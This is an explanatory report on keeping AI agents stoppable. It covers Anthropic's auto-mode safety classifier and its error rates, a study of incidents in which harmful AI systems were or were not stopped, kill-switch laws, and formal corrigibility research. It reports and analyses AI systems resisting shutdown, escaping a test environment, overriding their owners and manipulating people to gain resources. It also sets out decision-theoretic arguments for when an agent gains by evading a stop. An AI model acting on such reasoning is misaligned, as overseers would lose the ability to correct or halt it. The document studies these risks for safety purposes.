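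Anthropic tested attention more directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a special environment. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Real users may do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose and less reason to know which commands were out of place. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to explain by the artificial setting, because the setting stayed the same throughout.

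### Automatic checks in place of approvals

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, in which software answers most of the prompts a person would otherwise see. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, and the user can review them later through version control.

Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task.

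After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to a person. If it has no way to ask one, the harness ends the run. This is a sensible default, because an absent user's silence does not count as permission.

Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Actions tested | Number | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | blocked 0.4% |
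| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | allowed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | allowed 11% |

The second row matters most for bounded authority, but it is the least certain because it covers only 52 actions. The true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Working out what a vague instruction authorizes is therefore still difficult when the check is automated.

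The classifier clearly did better than the testers on the commands from the tester study. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, and the testers blocked six that it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

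When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It has since concluded that few people review actions that carefully, and on 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For routine commands, a classifier is probably better than a tired reviewer. But a person who no longer sees the prompts may know less about what the agent has been doing, which could make it harder to judge the cases the classifier refers to them.

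A narrow assistant can often avoid the problem by asking less often. In the bakery example, Dana's assistant asks her only about payments above $500, which might mean two or three prompts a month. She is much more likely to read those than a programmer is to read the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

### What stops AI systems that cause harm

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to study how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing damage. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding instructions, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400.

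For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements using a procedure registered before it was applied to the whole collection. Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80%. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In one case, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez's rules count this as no stop. The 80% therefore includes harms that were over before anyone could have reacted.

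In the other 241 incidents, something did interrupt the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organization's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

A built-in cut-off, which most people picture when they hear "kill switch", was the least common of the five. In most cases an organization had to decide to intervene.

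### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Of the 972 incidents in which the assistant was not stopped, 340 had a stop available that nobody used, as at Davis station. In the other 632, no stop was available, though one was possible. Perez divides these 632 by whether people lacked the legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping the assistant, or lacked the technical means itself.

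| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 (92%) | 11 |
| Societal | 129 (90%) | 14 |
| Informational | 236 (83%) | 50 |
| Physical | 13 (20%) | 51 |

Courts could at any time have stopped using the biased software that scored criminal defendants, but no institution had the job of suspending it, so this is an example of missing authority. In another case, a Tesla drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the bright sky, because the technology to stop it was missing.

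The pattern also changed with the system's autonomy. Authority was the missing element in 87% of cases involving systems that only produced an output, but in only 14% of those involving agents. This suggests builders of agents should worry first about whether a stop exists. However, the 14% is based on 35 incidents. The technical means was missing in 30 of them, and only six of those 30 involved software agents. Most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so the data are weak evidence about assistants that sort email or pay bills.

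Agents were nevertheless the systems most likely to be stopped, at 32% of incidents compared with 18% for the least autonomous systems. Perez found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, a chatbot kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

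### How far to trust the coding

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do for the first question.

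Agreement between the two models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perez re-examined 24 incidents that both models had coded alike and changed the coding of five. The 24 were deliberately chosen from the harder cases, so the error rate in the whole collection is probably lower, but the five corrections show that both models can make the same mistake.

The split between missing authority and missing technology deserves the most caution, because Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it. One coding rule also shifts the split toward missing authority by counting deepfakes and other fabricated content on platforms as cases where legal authority is missing, although reliable screening for such content is not technically feasible. A different rule would count many of these cases as missing technology.

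The database is also biased because stops that prevent any damage, such as an employee switching off an assistant that is behaving oddly, seldom become news. The true share of dangerous episodes that someone stops is therefore probably higher than 20%. The finding that built-in cut-offs were rare among recorded stops is more reliable than the legal and technical split, because it depends on what happened rather than on what might have happened.

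### Laws on stopping AI

Few laws specify who must be able to stop an AI system. Perez examined 40 laws, standards, international agreements and company policies and found binding requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for action against a service or its use, such as suspending the service or revoking a licence.

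This count leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, on older activities that now involve AI. It therefore misses rules like the UN requirement that drivers be able to override assisted steering, and somewhat understates how much law on stopping exists.

#### The European Union

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button. The organization using the system assigns the people who oversee it and must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities can order a system off the market, but the act gives them no power to use the button.

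The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the act that contains Article 14.

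Many narrow assistants will fall outside the rule even then. Being a safety component is one way for an AI system to count as high-risk, but the new regulation clarifies that AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component. An ordinary email assistant is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk, but an assistant that screens job applicants generally would, because the act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

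#### Korea

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause not to.

The act does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister may only recommend it, so an agency could order a company to activate something it doesn't have. Perez also doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body to support it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds funding for research into how to implement the function.

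#### The United States

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they point to an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment and the government's use of an export law to halt access to two Anthropic models. The bill had not become law by October.

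It would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful order to shut down, and unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

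The order could come only after an incident, which would be too late to prevent many harms. Perez adds that the bill does not cover the servers that run an agent's harness, so a harness could still carry out instructions it had already received.

A government order can also stop far more than necessary. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Any assistant that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working. The bill would allow a narrower response, such as suspending a single account or pattern of use. It would also direct the Secretary to consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

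## Corrigibility and the incentive to avoid shutdown

A stop control is more reliable when the system it controls has nothing to gain by avoiding it. Corrigibility researchers try to design AI systems that meet this condition. Much of their work concerns hypothetical agents that plan far ahead and could disable their own off switches, so its theorems apply only partly to an email assistant. But it gives the clearest account of how an agent could come to resist shutdown without anyone intending it.

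### The four requirements

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction. It sets four minimum requirements, which the table compares with interruptibility and bounded authority.

| Requirement | What the two narrower properties cover | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | Letting people turn it off | Accepting changes to its goals or program, and helping to make them |
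| Do not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers | Not using deception to prevent or provoke a stop | Honesty about everything else |
| Tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | Nothing | Looking after the controls |
| Preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any system it creates | Stopping its helpers and keeping its own limits in place | Keeping correction possible even when it creates successors or rewrites itself |

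Suppose an email assistant's stop button gets disconnected overnight. An assistant that merely leaves the button alone has done nothing to evade a stop, but a corrigible one would tell its owner about the fault.

An agent could meet all four requirements without keeping to its task. For example, a shopping assistant could buy an unwanted sofa, report the purchase honestly and accept correction. Bounded authority is therefore part of corrigibility only under broader definitions, such as Max Harms's, described below.

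Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown, because they doubt that penalties for resisting would be enough. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

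They also doubt that being uncertain about its goal would make an agent correctable. In their example, programmers build an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what provides it. The programmers expect to correct the agent by expressing dissatisfaction. But the agent might discover that drugs produce the most satisfaction, and then resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it had drugged everybody.

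### Utility indifference

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action with the highest average utility. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy such an agent if it misbehaves. The agent could respond by seizing the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the agent indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

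An agent rewarded for shutting down may still resist shutdown, or try to provoke it, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its task, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent expects 7. By diverting 1 point's worth of effort from the task, it could cut the chance of a press to 10% and expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it resists. If shutting down earns 20 points, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone, but 18.9 if it diverts the same effort to raising the chance of a press to 90%, so it tries to provoke one.

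Utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutdown so that neither outcome looks better. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work, U_S the one for shutting down properly, and *a* the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Soares and colleagues write the combined function as

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

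where E means the expected value. The compensation f(a) makes a press worth exactly as much, on average, as no press. In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 either way, and interfering with it is worth 9 either way. The agent leaves the button alone and, if someone presses it, shuts down.

However, the agent also has no reason to keep the stop in working order. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery obey the shutdown button would cost 1 point of ordinary work, and that machinery which ignored the button would be disastrous in a shutdown:

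| | Machinery ignores the button | Machinery obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| Value of the shutdown if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Compensation | 1,100 | 99 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 99 |

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would choose machinery that ignores the shutdown button, however little it gained and however bad the resulting shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in front of U_S, since any damage to the shutdown outcome raises the compensation by the same amount. An agent that could rewrite its own code would have no reason to keep its shutdown function, which violates the fourth requirement.

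Indifference also distorts how the agent treats bad news. In another example, the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, which earns it 5 points on average, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent earns 10 points when there is no press, and the compensation gives it 10 points when there is one. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though shutting down after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails. Safe interruptibility also has an agent act as though no interruption will come, but here the agent can exploit that assumption.

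A repair called causal indifference has the agent plan for two imagined cases, one with a shutdown order and one without, as if its actions could not affect which occurs. The agent then adds the values of the two cases. Machinery that ignores the button scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, and machinery that obeys it scores 99 + 0 = 99, so the agent now builds machinery that obeys it. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that this agent still has no incentive to give people the information they need to decide when to stop it. Arbital also raises a suspicion that ignoring real connections between the button and other events could leave the agent with badly wrong beliefs.

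### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another reason for an agent to accept shutdown: the person who controls the switch may have information the agent lacks. In their 2017 off-switch game, an assistant and a person share a goal, but only the person knows whether a proposed action would achieve it. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

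Suppose the assistant believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while switching off is worth 0. A person who never errs would approve the action only when it is good, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The assistant waits because the person can stop it from making a mistake.

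Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4 when *e* is above one third. The assistant then does better by acting without the person's approval, even though it has exactly the same goal as the person.

The threshold depends heavily on the assistant's confidence. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should override anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. That would be reasonable if its confidence were justified. But Carey and Everitt note that an agent with inaccurate initial beliefs may ignore instructions, which is when its owner most needs to correct it.

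Researchers have also questioned the assumptions that the two sides share exactly the same goal, that they interact only once and that asking carries no penalty, according to a summary of earlier work in Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. With the original numbers and a perfect human, waiting is no longer better once the penalty for asking exceeds 4 points. In a repeated game, an assistant that learns from a shutdown order that one action is bad may prefer to stay on and try another. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "stop" would help, because choosing "stop" would then indicate that no other action was worth trying.

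Garber and colleagues change another assumption by giving the assistant information that the person lacks. In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code for the job and knows which version it suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

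| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should approve the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs the version 1.0 code immediately, because a mistake there does little harm, and waits only with the other code. This raises the average payoff to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person may do better on average with an assistant that sometimes acts without giving them a chance to stop it.

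Honest communication can fix this. If the assistant tells the person which code it has written, the person can approve only the two compatible combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can share everything it has observed, letting the person make every decision is always among the best plans. In some games, though, giving the person more information or allowing only limited messages makes the best assistant wait less often.

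In all these versions, the assistant defers because the owner's decision is informative. The game therefore gives it no reason to obey an owner who stops a useful task on a whim, though she is entitled to stop it.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, examines which features of an agent's preferences would lead it to interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These choices change only the probability of a press, so interfering costs the agent nothing. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

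- **Option set independence:** its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward induction:** it predicts what would follow each choice and uses those predictions to decide.
- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** it cares about what happens, including whether someone presses the button, but not about whether it tried to interfere.
- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:** moving probability between two prospects that it values equally makes no difference to it.
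- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Thornley's first theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and to cause a press if it prefers to shut down. To outline the proof, suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and a 10% chance if the agent tries to prevent a press. An agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the press, because doing so makes staying on more likely and has no drawback that it cares about.

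An agent that did not care whether it stayed on would escape this theorem. The second theorem adds a premise, completeness, and shows why such an agent is hard to build. Given any two prospects, a complete agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. In Thornley's example, an agent can have a short run or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in either. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts.

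If this agent values a short run with three facts exactly as much as a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six can be ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about how long it runs. By the first theorem, it will try to influence the button whenever one of those pairs is at stake.

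According to the third theorem, an agent that will sometimes accept less now for more later will also, in some cases, accept less now to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button later. More patient agents will give up more for this influence. This is a problem because useful agents generally need to be patient.

Training an agent to dislike touching the button would violate the third premise. Thornley doubts this is safe, because developers could not be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation.

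### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Many people, for example, have no preference between a week in Rome and a week in the mountains, and a $10 discount on one would not give them a preference. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. If these people valued the trips exactly equally, any discount would make them prefer the discounted one.

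The remedy is to give the fact-finding agent no preference between runs of different lengths, however many facts each contains, so that it has little reason to interfere with the shutdown button. It would still prefer five facts to four between two runs of the same length.

Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, trained agents towards this goal with the method described earlier. Thorstad sets out the two scores they used to evaluate it in gridworlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button that changes the length of the game. If P(l) is the probability that the agent brings about a run of length *l*, the first score is

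Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them nine times in ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The second score is

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (coins expected in a run of length l) / (most coins an agent could expect in that length)

The trained gridworld agents came close to the best possible result on both, but the language models in the same study still often chose to influence shutdown.

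Thorstad objects that the second score does not reflect a loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every coin it can scores a perfect 1 for usefulness. It averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent that always extends the run collects 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

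This drawback arises only when an agent can affect how long it runs. If a harness fixes how long a bill-paying assistant runs, the assistant loses little by having no preference about it. But the training is also less useful for such an assistant, because it has few ways to avoid being stopped.

### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad also questions how much the shutdown theorems prove. He is addressing arguments that AI threatens human survival, so he asks whether agents would resist shutdown when someone had asked them to stop actions that were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

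Thorstad says that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. His dog would rather eat the things it finds on a walk, but drops them when asked. A request could change an agent's choice in a similar way, partly by changing its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks it will gain 20 points by continuing, unless there is a disaster, in which case it loses 1,000. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, continuing is worth 9.8 points on average. If an urgent request to stop raises that estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −31 points, and the agent prefers to shut down.

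The agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. It would then distinguish between interfering with the button after a request and interfering when nobody had objected. This distinction would violate Thornley's third premise, even if the agent had no special training about buttons.

Thorstad finds gaps in other arguments too, including the argument that almost any agent will resist shutdown because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent survives. An agent can have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and the argument needs a premise about how the agent weighs them. Most goals would also be harder to achieve in an existential catastrophe.

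Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made another argument in 2023, about agents in situations unlike their training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, and found that in some new situations most of those functions would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

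He also considers the experimental evidence weak. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, none of the tasks threatened serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of 13 models.

Thornley gives a partial answer by arguing that developers struggle to make agents always do what people want. Thorstad responds that an agent can fall short of that and still heed an urgent warning. The off-switch game suggests a stronger reply. A request changes an agent's beliefs only if the agent thinks the person might know better, so a confidently wrong agent may not heed it.

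Thorstad's objections are also less reassuring about ordinary stops than about catastrophes. When the owner of an email assistant stops it because she has changed her mind, her request doesn't signal danger, so the assistant has to comply simply because she asked. Its training must therefore have taught it to give weight to such requests. Thorstad's argument allows for the possibility of such training but does not show that current training achieves this.

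### A definition that includes the human

Carey and Everitt define a version of corrigibility that depends on the person as well as the agent. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time that people spend talking to it. It could talk a user out of leaving, or accept the request to end the conversation and then open a new window. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions, where H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the system and its helpers have shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the human:

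- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the human would not normally make the request.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse on average than stopping.
- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting down would not, on average, leave the human worse off than a chosen neutral level.

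Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent never makes the human worse off than that neutral level on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is at least neutral.

Each condition closes a gap left by the others. The people walking past the escalator at Davis station were not vigilant, although the escalator was obedient, and Yue's agent disobeyed her even though she was vigilant. Caution prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that its owner would lose more by stopping it than by putting up with it. An agent could do this by moving a company's records into a format that only it can read.

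The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Vigilance must hold with certainty, and designers need the human's true values to check whether an agent meets the second and third conditions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers could write those values down, they could simply tell the agent to pursue them. In practice, designers would have to use substitutes, such as requiring the agent to explain its plans and to favour reversible actions.

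Shutdown instructability also permits some manipulation, so it does not fully meet Soares and colleagues' second requirement. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the benefit outweighed the harm, a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it.

Carey and Everitt compare this with a "shutdown aligned" agent, which works out for itself when it should shut down. Such an agent needs less supervision and, if cautious, is also beneficial on average. But it may disregard people's instructions. If its owner came to want obedience, it could keep acting on its own estimate of her interests, and she would have no way to control it.

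### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not rely on the person's decision being informative. Nayebi gives the agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch as likely to work as it was before.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
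5. Do the task well.

The agent maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each U measures one objective and each weight α is larger than the next. The weights must differ enough that success at the task can never outweigh a breach of a safety objective.

For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so an agent that acts alone loses 20 points relative to waiting. It could gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on keeping options open and 2 on the task, for a total of 19, so it waits. It would also wait in the File Deletion Game, even where acting immediately would produce a better average result.

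Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent with suitable weights always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimizes its irreversible effects, and does the task as well as it can within those constraints. If the five scores are slightly inaccurate, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the error. These guarantees alone do not ensure that the agent is beneficial, because a person may approve something harmful. To ensure benefit, Nayebi borrows the assumptions of vigilance and caution from Carey and Everitt.

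A further theorem covers longer tasks and requires any helpers the agent creates to inherit the same objectives. Its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the task's largest possible contribution. The margin that protects the fourth objective is smaller than α₄, while M is more than four times α₄, so γ must be below 1/9.

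An agent that meets this condition values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, so it has little reason to plan. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added step, so it guarantees almost nothing for a coding assistant that takes hundreds of steps. Thornley's third theorem describes a similar tension, since the patience that makes an agent useful also makes it more willing to make sacrifices to influence its own shutdown.

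Even if the bounds were better, developers would still need accurate scores for all five objectives. Nayebi suggests some scores for language models, such as the probability that the model produces a stop signal and the accuracy of its factual statements. He also proves that no program can always tell whether an agent that an attacker might have altered will ever break the rules, though checking a fixed number of steps is feasible.

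### Corrigibility as a disposition

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes corrigibility more broadly than these formal definitions do. A corrigible agent, in his account, helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in effective control. He expects an agent that tries to do what its overseer wants to behave this way, because overseers generally want to stay in control. He also argues that a roughly corrigible agent would help people correct its remaining faults, so designers might not have to get everything right at the start.

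Harms (2024) argues in *0. CAST* that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal, since training it as one goal among many is probably a mistake. Harms describes a corrigible agent as one that sees itself as a possibly flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws. Even if this agent knew what its principal wanted deep down, it should not pursue that without direction.

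The two views can lead a narrow assistant to act differently. Suppose an email assistant is almost certain that its owner would be happier without a newsletter she reads every day. An agent of Christiano's kind might unsubscribe her if it judged that she would approve. Harms's agent might mention the idea, but it wouldn't unsubscribe her until she told it to.

Staying within the scope of a task also follows from Harms's definition. An agent told to draw cats should not build a factory to draw them, because building one would be expensive and hard to reverse, whereas the agent's principal can easily ask for more drawings.

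Harms's proposal remains largely untested. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially no experiments had followed it. He has also concluded that his attempt to express the goal mathematically would reward disastrous behaviour, including becoming incorrigible.

### What developers ask of their models

Some AI companies have included parts of corrigibility in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight. A model may object to an instruction and decline work it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction or shutdown by lying, sabotaging tasks or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic gives this requirement priority over the model's wider ethical judgment because training may have left the model with mistaken values without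 anyone noticing.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from adopting goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or accumulating resources. It also required highly autonomous models to have an agreed scope, which covered the sub-goals they could pursue, the side effects they could cause and when they had to stop unless a person renewed approval. Anthropic's rules resemble the first two of the four requirements set out by Soares and colleagues. OpenAI's agreed scope is a form of bounded authority, which none of the four covers.

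## Whether interruption and limits are enough for a narrow assistant

Nobody has yet shown how to build a fully corrigible assistant, or how to check that one is fully corrigible. Millions of people already use assistants, so it matters whether a narrow one can be safe with less. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. The assistant's task, tools and running time are narrow.
2. Software or hardware outside the model caps the harm it can do.
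3. Someone can stop it before any harm becomes irreversible.
4. It has neither the ability nor a reason to defeat the stop or the limits.

If all four conditions hold, the damage will be small even if the assistant misunderstands its owner or doesn't care about being correctable. Even a well-meaning assistant makes mistakes, so "safe" here means that its owner could accept the worst it can do.

### Where the argument comes from

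In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) for assuming that advanced AI would act on its own. His critique, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contrasts agents with tools such as Google Maps. Both calculate which action would score best. An agent then takes that action, whereas Google Maps shows the driver the best route and lets them decide. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate calculating from acting, and that a tool would have no reason to trick its user.

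*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that AI could supply many separate services instead of one all-purpose agent. Translation is its main example. A translation system gets better as it learns more history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the text. Other writers had argued that a wide range of goals would lead a capable system to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. For a system translating one sentence, planning for next year is wasted effort, and training for efficiency would tend to remove it.

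Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that acts on a series of limited orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort. If someone tells it to paint a car pink, it paints that car and stops. It can ask about unclear orders and needs only enough power for the task.

All three proposals concern systems far more capable than an email assistant. If a bounded task would restrain a superhuman translator, it should also restrain a weaker one. But the proposals barely cover the ordinary failures of today's assistants, such as losing an instruction or finding a password in the wrong file.

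### A general model in a narrow role

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. His report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model for each service. Drexler later restated his view to account for large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. But most narrow assistants still contain a model that could do much more than the assistant's job.

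Giving such a model a narrow role may change very little. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords, and worked out which of them three coding agents could bring about in each of their modes. OpenCode's planning mode restricts its main agent's use of the ordinary file-editing tool, but OpenCode could still reach the same 537 outcomes as in its building mode because it could run commands, which can also edit files. Gemini CLI cannot run commands in its planning mode, where it could reach only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in its other modes.

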